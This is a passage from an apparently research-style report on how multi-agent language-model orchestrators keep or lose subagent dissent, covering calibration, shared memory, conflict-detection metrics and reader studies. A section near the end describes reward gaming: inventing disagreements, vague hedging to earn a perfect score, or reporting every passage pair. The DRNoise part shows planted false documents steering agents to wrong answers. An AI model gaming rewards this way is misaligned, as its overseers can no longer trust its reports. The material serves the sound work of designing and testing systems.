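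In 2021, five bodies favoured natural exposure and one favoured a laboratory incident. But the five had low confidence and the one had moderate confidence, so the count alone made the majority view look firmer than it was. The summary helped readers by giving reasons for both views. The majority gave weight to Chinese officials' lack of advance knowledge and the many ways an animal could have infected someone, while the minority stressed the risks of research on coronaviruses. The summary also listed evidence that might change the agencies' minds, such as information on the earliest cases.

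The label "undecided", like an average, did not show whether an agency's analysts disagreed. In the three undecided agencies, some analysts favoured natural exposure, some favoured a laboratory incident and others thought the two equally likely. An agency whose analysts all thought the odds were even would also have been listed as undecided.

The next public report named some of the agencies that the 2021 version had left unnamed, but it dropped their confidence levels. ODNI (2023) identified the Energy Department and the FBI as the agencies that favoured a laboratory incident, and added that they did so "for different reasons", which it did not explain. Readers need both an agency's name and its confidence level to weigh its dissent.

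In January 2025 the CIA moved from undecided to favouring a laboratory origin for COVID-19. A spokesperson quoted by CBS News said the agency had low confidence in this judgment and still considered both explanations plausible. The change did not result from new intelligence, according to Fortune (2025). According to a memo from that month, quoted in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, the CIA had decided "to more precisely define its position". Two unnamed agencies had also changed some of their confidence levels because of new reporting, but the details are hidden in the released memo.

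None of these statements gives a probability. "More likely" could mean 51% or 90%, so the CIA may have changed its estimate only slightly, and two agencies on opposite sides may be closer to each other than to some agencies on their own side. The 2021 summary also broke the rule in Directive 203 by stating "with low confidence" that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered". A reader could take "low confidence" to mean that engineering was quite likely, when the phrase meant the evidence was poor.

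By June 2026 the public account no longer showed the split. ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, a statement announcing the release of documents about the former health official Anthony Fauci, treated a laboratory origin as established. It included no agency's judgment or confidence level, so readers could not tell whether the agencies that had favoured natural exposure had changed their minds.

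### Can a language model's stated confidence be trusted?

Reporting each subagent's probability is useful only if the probabilities mean something. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% turn out to be true. A common measure groups N claims by their stated confidence and compares each group with its results:

calibration error = Σ (n ÷ N) × |share of claims that were true − average stated confidence|

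Here n is the number of claims in a group. An agent that rates 100 claims at 90% and is right about 70 of them has an error of 20 percentage points.

If 26% of old factory sites are contaminated, an agent that answers "26%" for every site has no calibration error, but its answers don't help a buyer tell one site from another. To help the buyer, an agent's estimates have to be well calibrated and also higher for the contaminated sites than for the clean ones.

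Models have often been overconfident on hard questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had models state their confidence with each answer on their benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The leading models of early 2025 got most of the questions wrong, often with high confidence. Newer models score much higher on the exam, so those results do not show how well calibrated the newer models are. Agreement between agents is not a safe substitute for stated confidence, because PoTRE's four agents were often wrong on the same exam even when they all agreed.

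The wording of an answer also affects how much people trust it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. An orchestrator that rewrites a tentative report in fluent prose may therefore make readers more confident without adding evidence.

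A summary also needs to preserve the doubt expressed in the original findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the researchers had, even when instructed to be accurate, and three of them did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The study measured how widely a summary applied a finding, not whether it preserved a stated probability, so it is only indirect evidence about an orchestrator. But a model that turns a result about one group of patients into a claim about patients in general has removed a qualification, as the editors of the 2002 white paper did when they cut "we judge".

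## How can an orchestrator be built and tested to report disagreement?

A designer can preserve dissent at every step from the assignment to the final edit, and researchers have tested some of these steps separately. The evidence is strongest for letting agents use overlapping sources and for storing conflicting values side by side. Having the dissenting subagent check the final wording is still mostly a proposal.

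### Assignment: let the sources overlap

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, systems caught the most conflicts when subagents could share documents and the orchestrator could open the originals. Matched cases suggest that overlap helps because it lets one subagent see both sides of a conflict. In 111 cases under compulsory delegation, a single subagent had read both conflicting figures, and the final report flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for an agent working alone on the same ones. In another 190 cases, different subagents had read the two figures, and the system flagged 10.0% of the conflicts, compared with 18.9% for the lone agent.

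Giving every document to every subagent would lose most of the efficiency gained by delegating. It would be more efficient for subagents to share only the documents that the main conclusion depends on. In the factory case, the subagent with the seller's papers could also read the 2019 assessment. The orchestrator could also open an original document only when two reports seem to conflict or when a main claim has a single source. The study tested neither approach.

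Subagents can also share findings while they work. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system in which agents publish short messages to a common store and search it for one another's work. The researchers tested it on software manuals, inserting 20 contradictions into 320 passages from each project. With Claude Sonnet 5, one agent found 10.6% of the contradictions and eight found 57.5%.

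Some of that gain probably comes from having more agents. In a test with a smaller model and 160 passages, one agent found 4.1% of the contradictions, four independent agents found 8.1%, and four that could read one another's messages found 10.0%.

ScaleMAS ranks search results partly by how often other messages cite them. For eight agents running the smaller model, this ranking raised the share of contradictions found from 9.7% to 23.1%. But a new message starts with no citation weight, so a lone objection may appear below popular findings until another agent cites it. A designer could exempt messages that contradict earlier ones from this ranking, but Qi and colleagues did not test this.

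### Handoff: use a fixed report form

A fixed form makes it harder for a subagent to leave out an objection without noticing. The form proposed here has seven fields.

| Field | What the subagent enters |
|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion it would defend |
| Evidence | The finding itself, with figures and any crucial wording copied exactly |
| Source | The document and page, and who produced it |
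| Likelihood | A percentage |
| Confidence | Low, moderate or high, with the reason |
| Contradicts the brief | Anything that conflicts with what the orchestrator told it, or "none" |
| Not examined | Documents it could not open, and places or dates the evidence does not cover |

The last field addresses a failure described in *Lost in Delegation* (2026). An orchestrator asked another agent to get economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site's rules for robots blocked the agent, but the agent did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Similarly, "no record of a clean-up" in a summary could mean either that the subagent read all the papers and found no record, or that it could not open half the files.

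Researchers already use similar forms. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), the first of two research agents gives its answer, quotes up to two supporting sentences, analyses what might be wrong and marks its confidence as high or low. If it finds no uncertainty, it has to say so. The "none" in the proposed form has the same purpose, since an empty field could mean the subagent never looked.

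A structured form alone may achieve little. *REPORT-OPS* (2026) describes a system that writes reports about high-performance computers. Converting its raw evidence into structured records raised the accuracy of its explanations only from 30.53% to 33.95%, and none of the explanatory reports met the passing standard. Accuracy reached 55.54% after the researchers also added expert knowledge and automatic checks of each claim.

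The form also can't preserve a figure that a subagent leaves out because it looks ordinary. The orchestrator could ask every subagent in advance for specific facts, such as all sampling dates and locations, whether or not they seem important. Zhang and colleagues list changes to reporting as future work, so nobody can yet say how many of the lost conflicts such a form would preserve.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) offers a good model for testing an orchestrator. Its experiment on passing requirements between agents keeps the process and the basic prompt the same and varies only the handoff. One version uses free text and another uses structured fields. A third adds a checker that can require one repair. If the checker rejects the result again, the system declines to decide. A similar test for dissents would show whether any improvement in reporting them came from the fields or the checker.

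### Storage: keep both claims

Many systems store findings in a shared memory, where a later value can overwrite an earlier one before the orchestrator sees either. Volkov, Li and Luo (2026), in *StateFuse*, describe a memory that keeps both. Each claim has a key, made up of a subject and a property, along with a value, a confidence level, a time and links to its evidence. StateFuse works in four steps:

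1. Agents add claims, evidence and corrections to a history that nobody can edit.
2. When two agents' histories meet, the system combines them by set union, O₁ ∪ O₂. A union discards nothing, and the order of arrival doesn't matter.
3. The system sets aside withdrawn claims and groups the rest by key. If a property should have one value but has several, it creates a conflict object that lists them all.
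4. For a particular task, a program called a resolver can choose one value or decline to choose. It cannot change the history.

Suppose one agent records a project deadline of March 25 and another records March 26. An ordinary memory might keep only the later entry. StateFuse creates a conflict object containing both dates. If a planner picks one, it records its decision without deleting the other date.

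The main test used 282 questions with conflicting facts from a public benchmark. StateFuse answered 97.5% correctly. A memory that kept only the latest value did equally well, because that value was usually right, but it never exposed the conflict, while StateFuse did in every case. A simple list of all the values matched StateFuse on both measures.

A cautious resolver that declined to answer when a conflict was close reduced wrong answers only from 2.5% to 2.1%, while accuracy fell to 64.9%. The system declined about 93 questions for each wrong answer it avoided. An orchestrator that gives its best answer and mentions the conflict avoids most of that loss of accuracy.

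Caution helped more in a second test of 50 artificial tasks, in which agents could check facts before acting. With the cautious resolver, StateFuse and the simpler memories that kept conflicting values all reached the right result in every task. StateFuse without the cautious resolver succeeded in 80% of tasks, and the overwriting memory in 60%. Volkov and colleagues conclude that StateFuse makes conflicts visible and corrections traceable but is not generally more accurate.

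Two features of StateFuse limit its use for dissents. First, it detects conflicts only between claims with the same key. "The site is clean" and "borehole seven contained solvent" would probably have different keys, so StateFuse would keep both but create no conflict object. Second, it lets an agent withdraw a value wherever it appears, including in claims that arrive later. This helps remove copies of an error, but an orchestrator that withdrew "solvent present" would also deactivate a second subagent's independent discovery of solvent. A designer should therefore let agents withdraw only their own claims.

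### Synthesis: compare first, then write

Summarising systems usually read conflicting inputs and reconcile them while writing. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) argues that this tends to favour the majority and play down minority opinions. Its method uses a separate procedure to merge structured opinions, then has a language model put the result into words.

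An orchestrator could do something similar with the report forms, although the complete procedure described here is a proposal. It would list the claims about each point, check whether they concern the same place, date and measurement, and open the originals where the claims seem to conflict. It would then consider whether the reader might act differently if the minority were right. If so, it should put the dissent both in the summary and beside the judgment it disputes, as in the best intelligence estimates.

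*Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) describes the closest working system, Meta Council, which is designed to preserve dissent. Several agents play different experts and analyse a question without seeing one another's work. Each gives a recommendation, a confidence score, its main considerations, the risks and any "dissenting points". Another model then writes a document with seven parts: a summary, an analysis by theme, points of agreement, dissenting views, a table of risks, a recommended action and an overall confidence score. Each dissent appears with the agent's name, confidence and assigned weight.

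The format is useful, but the evidence that it preserves valuable dissents is weak. Liu asked the agents where a reasonable expert might disagree with their own recommendation, which is closer to asking for a devil's advocate's objection than for a finding that contradicts the group. In panels running one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, an average of 4.4 to 5.0 of the five agents raised such points, so the presence of a dissent was almost uninformative. A measure of whether the dissents were correct was near zero in every experiment, which Liu attributes to the difficulty of scoring free text.

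The evaluation scored answers to open-ended questions by how closely their words matched a reference answer, and no human experts judged them. On medical questions, the synthesis scored 0.131 and the most confident single agent scored 0.083, a relative gain of 58%. Both scores are low, however, and an answer that combines several agents' points may match more words because it covers more ground.

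The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret but mixed. Each set had 20 questions.

| Questions | Most confident agent | Majority vote | Meta Council synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| Law | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| Software engineering | 80% | 75% | 50% |

In five further runs on the mixed questions, with different panels, the synthesis averaged 79% and the vote 74%. But in law and software, the synthesis did much worse than the most confident agent. Liu suggests that agents without the right expertise diluted a correct answer. The synthesis had an average confidence of 0.50 in every reported comparison, whether it was right half or three quarters of the time. A designer could borrow Meta Council's layout, but should not rely on its confidence score or assume that its synthesis is more accurate.

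### Review: show the dissenter the draft

After drafting the synthesis, the orchestrator can send the dissenting subagent the relevant passage and ask whether it represents the finding correctly. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a similar step in simulated political deliberation. A mediator model combines the positions of several lawmaker agents into one statement and shows it to them. The agents judge how well the statement represents their views and identify what to keep, add or correct. The mediator then revises it over several rounds.

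That mediator produces a statement that bridges the agents' views, whereas an orchestrator must describe their disagreement accurately. Repeated rounds could also push a dissenter towards the majority, as happened in the debate experiments. It is probably safer to hold one round and ask the subagent "Is this what you found?" instead of "Do you agree?" The system should store the subagent's original report before the review, so that a tester can see whether the subagent changed its view and why. No study discussed here measures how often such a review keeps a dissent from being lost.

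### ConflictScore: does the answer admit the conflict?

A tester can check a few answers by hand, but large tests need an automatic measure. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that compares an answer with each source document separately. Many earlier measures accept a claim if any document supports it, even when another contradicts it.

ConflictScore has three steps:

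1. A language model splits the answer into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with every document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.
3. It combines the labels into two scores.

For one claim, let S be the number of supporting documents and C the number that contradict it. The claim is conflicted if both are above zero. The scores are:

count score = conflicted claims ÷ all claims

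ratio score = average of C ÷ (S + C) across the claims

Lower ConflictScore values are better. Four of the five factory reports support the claim "The land is clean" and one contradicts it, so the claim is conflicted and its ratio is 0.2. The qualified claim "Four lines of inquiry found no contamination, but a 1991 survey found solvent" avoids this. ConflictScore counts partial support as support, so all five reports support the qualified claim and none contradicts it.

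In a test on 2,293 claims, the method recognised 90.1% of the conflicted ones and correctly classified 97.7% of the others as not conflicted. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and found that 28 came from faulty labels in the test data.

They then had three models write short reports from contradictory documents. Roughly half the claims in these reports were conflicted. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts hardly helped. The most detailed instructions lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's count score only from 0.513 to 0.502 and raised Qwen3-32B's from 0.539 to 0.558.

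ConflictScore itself may be part of the problem. The detailed instructions required models to attribute information to its sources, which can produce separate claims such as "A reports X" and "B reports Y". ConflictScore can count each claim as one-sided even if the whole passage is balanced. An orchestrator could therefore score worse for printing a minority view in its own paragraph, as intelligence agencies do.

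Liu and colleagues also used ConflictScore to correct answers. A model used ten web pages to answer two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, then answered again after being shown the conflicts ConflictScore had identified in its answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for a prompt that only encouraged attention to evidence. Where ConflictScore found a conflict, the second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

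In one case, the model first answered correctly that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, then switched to a wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing it was illegal too. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so an orchestrator can use it to detect that sources conflict but not to decide which one to trust. The experiment also measured whether the model chose the right option, not whether it reported the minority view.

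Checking every claim against every document is slow, because an answer with 20 claims and 40 documents needs 800 comparisons. An orchestrator could check the claims against the five subagent reports instead, but it would miss anything the subagents left out of their reports.

### A reward model that checks for missed conflicts

Developers can also train a model to handle conflicts by rewarding good answers. A reward model is a model that scores another model's output during training. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, built a benchmark for reward models that judge an answer together with the documents behind it. The judge checks six things in order and stops at the first failure:

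1. The main claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two cited sources support it.
3. Those sources have independent origins.
4. The answer has not missed a conflict between sources. The possible labels are "consistent", "conflict identified" and "conflict missed".
5. If the sources agree, the answer does not overstate or understate the consensus. If they conflict, it attributes the disagreement to particular sources.
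6. If they conflict, the answer weighs their authority, age and internal consistency.

The score is the number of the failed step, or 7 if the answer passes every step that applies. An answer that ignores a conflict therefore scores 4.

The researchers first examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic check of the answer itself. Of these, 32 (12.5%) missed a conflict among their sources, another 16 acknowledged a conflict but attributed it poorly, and only 5 handled one properly through the last step. A further 85 cited several pages that traced back to too few independent origins. These rates may not apply elsewhere because the assistant is a single service and its data are mainly in Chinese.

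Answers that handled conflicts well were too rare to train on, so the researchers rewrote answers to produce every kind of success and failure. Other models and human experts checked the benchmark's 1,160 examples. After training on separate examples, a small model, Qwen3-4B, gave the exact score for 83.9% of the benchmark examples, up from 38.3%.

Zhao and colleagues then used this model as the reward to train another model to write answers from fixed sets of documents. On 512 questions, an independent judge's average score for the answers rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Much of the gain came from better citation, since the number of answers that failed the first step fell from 186 to 20.

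The effect on missed conflicts was much smaller. The number of answers that failed at the fourth step rose from 63 to 110 because more answers reached it. Among the answers that did, the share that missed a conflict fell from 39% (63 of 161) to 35% (110 of 316). The reward clearly improved the use of sources, but developers should check the score for each step before concluding that a model has learned to report disagreement.

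### Counting dissents from start to finish

Neither method measures directly whether a subagent's dissent reaches the reader. Three simple ratios would do so:

retention = material dissents in the final answer ÷ material dissents in the subagents' full records

genuineness = reported dissents that a subagent actually made ÷ all reported dissents

attribution accuracy = genuine reported dissents credited to the right subagent and source ÷ all genuine reported dissents

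A dissent is material when the reader might act differently if it were true. Testers should decide which dissents are material before they see the final answers. They should count a dissent as retained only if the reader can tell what is disputed and on what evidence, so a statement like "Some uncertainty remains" would not count.

Suppose the subagents' records contain 40 material dissents. Their reports include 30, and the final answers include 24 of those. Retention is 75% at the handoff and 80% at the synthesis, or 60% overall, so the handoff is the first thing to fix. If the answers also contain 4 dissents that no subagent made, genuineness is 24 out of 28, or 86%. If 22 of the 24 have the right source, attribution accuracy is 92%.

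Testers can plant dissents in some tasks and leave others without any. Some planted dissents should be wrong, to test whether the orchestrator reports them without adopting them. Planted documents must also look ordinary, or a model could learn to detect them instead of detecting conflicts. A simple rule based on date format, clean text and length identified 90.5% of Zhao and colleagues' planted documents without a false alarm, before they matched the documents to the surrounding pages.

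### How a model could game the reward

If developers reward an orchestrator every time it mentions a conflict, its easiest strategy is to mention one in every answer. It could invent a disagreement or add "some sources differ" to each paragraph. Rewarding subagents for dissenting would create the same problem earlier in the process.

A penalty for invented dissents changes the incentive. Suppose a genuine dissent earns 1 point and an invented one costs λ (lambda) points. If the orchestrator thinks a dissent is genuine with probability p, reporting it pays only when:

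p > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 4, p has to exceed 80%. This need not discourage honest reporting, because the orchestrator can read a subagent's report to check whether the subagent made the objection. An objection is "genuine" here if a subagent made it, whether or not it is correct, which would be much harder to check.

Existing measures also have loopholes. An orchestrator could get a perfect ConflictScore by leaving the disputed subject out of its answer, or by writing that the land "may or may not be clean". The contradiction test by Qi and colleagues does not penalise false reports, and it counts a contradiction as found if a reported pair contains the altered passage. An agent could therefore score 100% by dividing all 320 passages into 160 pairs and reporting every pair. This scoring rule may be adequate for comparing systems, but it would be a poor training reward.

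A reward model can also score tone instead of judgment. In early data from Zhao and colleagues, about 81% of the examples of badly weighed conflicts used emphatic language. A model trained on them could have learned to penalise confident wording, so the researchers made the tone neutral.

They also propose a check for inflated scores. If all the support for a claim comes from one origin, an honest answer cannot score above 3. A higher score means the judge made a mistake or the model has learned to present copies as independent sources. A similar check for dissents would use tasks in which all the subagents agree, so any dissent in the answers would be invented.

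### The factory example, completed

In the factory case, the orchestrator sends every subagent the seller's statement that nobody has ever found contamination on the site. The five subagents return these reports, in which "likelihood" means the chance that the land is contaminated.

| Source | Claim | Evidence | Likelihood | Confidence | Contradicts the brief | Not examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
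| 1. Regulator's permits and inspections | The land is clean | No recorded spills or violations since 1994 | 10% | Moderate: inspectors rarely tested soil | None | Records before 1994 |
| 2. Seller's 2019 assessment | The land is clean | 14 soil samples within legal limits | 10% | Moderate: the seller paid for it | None | Soil outside the yard and main hall |
| 3. Groundwater tests | The land is clean | No solvent in two wells | 10% | Low: only two wells | None | The soil itself |
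| 4. Maps, photographs and news | The land is clean | No reports of dumping; a paint shop, since demolished, on a 1985 map | 10% | Moderate: photographs miss small spills | None | Activity inside the buildings |
| 5. Seller's old papers | The buyer should not treat the land as clean | A 1991 survey found solvent in one of twelve boreholes; no record of a clean-up | 90% | Moderate: the survey is old | Yes: the seller denied any past contamination | Papers after 2005, which the seller did not supply |

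Before drafting, the orchestrator compares the claims that might conflict.

| Point | Reports | Can both be true? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil beside the paint shop | Solvent in 1991 (5); apparently no samples there in 2019 (2) | Yes, but the conclusions about the land conflict | Print the dissent |
| Groundwater and soil | Clean wells (3); solvent in soil (5) | Yes | Include the wells as evidence against the dissent |
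| Past contamination | None, according to the seller (brief); solvent found (5) | No | Tell the buyer |
| Year the factory opened | 1962 (1); 1964 (4) | No | Leave out, because it does not affect the purchase |

The orchestrator opens the 2019 sampling map and finds that the nearest sample came from 60 metres away from the former paint shop. It also opens the 1991 survey and confirms the solvent reading. Its first draft mentions "an old survey that raised the possibility of solvent". The fifth subagent reviews the draft and replies that the surveyors measured solvent in the soil, so "possibility" is wrong. It also reads the groundwater results but keeps its estimate. The subagent then writes its own minority view, which ordinary software inserts unchanged:

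> The land is probably clean, but one of the five subagents disagrees because of a 1991 soil survey. A new borehole at the former paint shop before signing could help settle the matter. The other four subagents put the chance of contamination at 10%, based on the regulator's records, a 2019 assessment, groundwater tests and the site's history. However, the 2019 assessors took no samples within 60 metres of the former paint shop. The dissenting subagent, which read the seller's papers, wrote, "The buyer should not treat the land as clean. I put the chance of contamination at 90%. A 1991 survey found solvent in the borehole beside the paint shop, and the papers contain no record of a clean-up. Clean groundwater at two wells does not show that the soil is clean. My confidence is moderate because the survey is old." No other subagent read the survey. It contradicts the seller's statement that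 nobody has found contamination on the site, so the buyer should ask the seller about it.

This answer would score 100% for retention, genuineness and attribution accuracy. ConflictScore might still give it a lower score, because four of the five reports contradict the first sentence of the minority view when that sentence is taken alone.

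## When does reporting a dissent mislead the reader?

In the completed factory answer, the four subagents that found clean land share one sentence, while the dissenter is quoted for five sentences. A buyer could think that the evidence is evenly balanced. Media critics use the term false balance for giving a strong claim and a weak one similar prominence, which leads readers to conclude that experts are more divided than they are.

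### False balance survives exact numbers

One remedy is to give the count, as the factory answer does. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether that is enough. In one experiment, 393 people in the United States read a statement about economics and a table showing what share of a panel of economists agreed with it. Some also read two comments and were told in the instructions that one came from each side.

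On a carbon tax, for example, 93% of the panel agreed with the statement and 2% disagreed. On issues with this much consensus, people who read the two comments perceived considerably less agreement among the economists than people who read only the table did. They were also less inclined to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On issues that divided the panel, the comments made little difference. Perceived agreement was much the same whether the table came before or after the comments.

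Similar experiments with film reviews found smaller effects, which were largest when people had to rate every comment they read. A dissent may therefore mislead readers more when they study it closely than when they skim it.

A study of climate coverage described by Northwestern University (2022) found that false balance can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found that a single repetition made sceptical claims seem truer, even to people who accept the science. Following the advice to print a dissent both in the summary and beside the judgment it disputes may therefore make a weak dissent more credible through repetition alone.

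The usual reply is weight-of-evidence reporting, which gives each position prominence in proportion to the evidence for it. According to *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, earlier studies found that this can limit the damage misleading newspaper reports do to readers' beliefs. Koehler's results suggest that numbers alone don't convey that weight strongly enough, so the orchestrator should describe the majority's evidence as concretely as the dissenter's. In the factory answer, "14 soil samples within legal limits and no solvent in two wells" would convey the weight of the evidence better than "a 2019 assessment" and "groundwater tests".

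Koehler measured how much agreement people perceived, but not whether they made worse decisions. A buyer who overestimates the disagreement might pay for an unnecessary borehole, while one who never hears of the solvent might face a far larger clean-up bill. False balance is a good reason to change how an answer presents a dissent, but not to omit one with stakes like these.

### What people do when AI systems disagree

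In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70% of the time. The participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They answered before and after reading the advice. The table gives average rates for panels of three models.

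| Prediction | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous panel | Switched to a correct majority: 2:1 split | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: 2:1 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Speed dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When one model dissented, people resisted the majority more often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Whether that helps depends on how often the majority is right. Because the splits came from the models themselves, the unanimous cases may also have differed in difficulty, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the dissent. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of human teams answering questions with several AI systems, similarly found that teams more often failed to use correct AI advice when the systems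 disagreed.

Disagreement had no such effect in a study of used-car prices. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether each price was reasonable. Everyone saw an overall recommendation from GPT-5.1, and some also saw two separate assessments from it, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall recommendation was right 75% of the time whether the two assessments agreed or not.

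When the assessments agreed, seeing them made people follow correct advice more often (80.0% against 70.8%) but override wrong advice less often (25.0% against 37.5%). When the assessments conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference. People treated agreement as confirmation, although it did not indicate whether the advice was right. Earlier research described by Strueder and Windschitl likewise suggests that people are often insensitive to whether their advisers are independent. An orchestrator that writes "four of five subagents agree" may therefore mislead readers more by reporting the agreement than by reporting the dissent.

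In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, participants saw several separate recommendations, while in Mishra and colleagues' experiment they saw one recommendation with the conflict beneath it. The factory answer is closer to the second, so a bare note that one subagent disagrees might have no effect. Mishra and colleagues suggest telling people why the assessments conflict and what the conflict means for reliability, but they have not tested this. In their experiment, conflict did not predict errors, so people lost nothing by ignoring it. People might respond differently if conflict did predict errors.

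### Reports too long to use

Each dissent takes time to read, and more opinions do not always lead to better decisions. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, three models improved accuracy over one in two of three tasks, but five brought no further gain. With five models, people's answers improved in every task after a 4:1 split, but after a 3:2 split they did not improve significantly in any task, and confidence fell in two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to hesitation and information overload. However, participants' ratings of how much the AI confused them did not differ significantly between panel sizes, so overload is only one possible explanation.

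Some products leave the comparison largely to the reader. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes Council, a mode of the company's research agent. Council gives the same question to an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, and each writes a complete report. A third model, the judge, then writes a cover letter on where the reports agree, where they differ in magnitude, framing or interpretation, and what each contributes that the other doesn't. According to Microsoft's support page, users need to belong to Frontier, an early-access programme, to use Council.

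Council keeps both full reports, so a reader can check whether the judge has played down a disagreement. But the reader then has three documents to read, and the two models get equal space even if one has stronger evidence. Both models may also have relied on the same web page. Microsoft promises on its support page that users can choose between the reports "with higher confidence", but a more confident user can still choose the wrong one. The benchmark scores in the blog post are for another feature, Critique, in which one model reviews another's draft, so they are not evidence about Council.

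A research answer could keep the full reports one click away, as Council does, but show only the dissents that matter to the decision. Tsuchiya and Baba propose making conflicting reasons easy to compare, but warn that filtering out too much disagreement could bring back overreliance.

### Listing every view to avoid a judgment

An orchestrator that lists five views without endorsing any cannot be wrong about which is correct, but it leaves the hardest part of the work, choosing between them, to a reader who has usually seen less of the evidence.

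Readers are not especially good at combining conflicting estimates. *Integration of Discrepant Sales Forecasts*, by Roggeveen and Johar, reports five experiments on how people combine two conflicting projections. People thought of a range of plausible sales and inappropriately used it to weight the projections, which biased their estimates. A buyer who sees only "10%" and "90%" could similarly judge each number by what seems normal for a factory instead of by the soil survey. Strueder and Windschitl describe research in which people who received two verbal forecasts, such as "rather likely", often reached a more extreme judgment than either forecast. This happened less often with percentages.

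The orchestrator should therefore give its own answer, with a probability and reasons, before it reports who disagrees. Journalists who follow weight-of-evidence reporting have to find out where most of the evidence lies, but not what is true. That standard is too low for an orchestrator whose reader has to decide whether to buy the factory. A designer can test an answer by deleting the dissent. If the remaining text does not answer the question, the orchestrator has used the dissent to avoid making a judgment.

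### One bad document

A dissent can also come from a source that is wrong. *DRNoise* (2026), a benchmark published in July, measures how much damage one such source can do. Each of its 100 tasks has a single correct answer that an agent can work out from ordinary business records. Two separate sets of records lead to this answer, but no document states it. The researchers run each task twice with the same question, truthful records and search interface, but the second run adds one plausible document that directly states a different answer.

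One task is to identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The vendor directory, certificate entries and delivery records point to Brindle Components. The added document, a short review in a trade publication, names Orison Fabrication.

The table shows the results for the four models that did well without the false document. The last column gives the share of tasks a model solved in the first run but answered with the planted falsehood in the second.

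| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

Accuracy fell by between 66 and 88 percentage points, even though the agents found true records. In one set of GPT-5.4 runs, the agent retrieved both the false document and at least one truthful record in all 100 tasks. But it searched less, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and gathered a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45.

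The paper includes a simple model of why stopping early is so costly. Suppose an agent needs m further steps to refute a false claim and, having seen the claim, has a probability s of stopping before each step. If it gives the false answer whenever it stops early, the chance of a false answer is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each of the five remaining steps, it is wrong 67% of the time, even if it reasons perfectly once it has the evidence. A larger search budget does not help once the agent has stopped.

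False claims often misled the model even when their source had little apparent authority. GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer in 84.0% of the tasks it had solved when the claim appeared in a trade review, 82.7% when it appeared in an official-looking audit report and 54.3% when it appeared in an anonymous forum post. A general instruction to verify evidence raised accuracy only from 12% to 28%. Instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 64% or 67%, but they were tailored to this kind of trap. When given all the records directly, the model was right in 91% of tasks despite the false document.

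*DRNoise* tested single agents, but its results also suggest a problem for systems with subagents. If one subagent finds the trade review, Orison appears in the answer as a confident dissent. If four find it, Orison becomes the majority view, and the dissenter is the subagent that pieced together the delivery records. The orchestrator can't tell which case it is in from the vote or from how confident the wording is, and technical detail is no more reliable, as Curveball's reports showed.

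When the orchestrator reports a dissent, it therefore needs to identify the source, state whether that source contains the underlying records or only a conclusion, and explain why it did not adopt the dissent. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* gives some support for including the explanation, because exposing the technique behind a misleading argument reduced the argument's influence. However, that research covered misleading arguments, and many dissents are honest mistakes or correct.

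### A rule for inclusion

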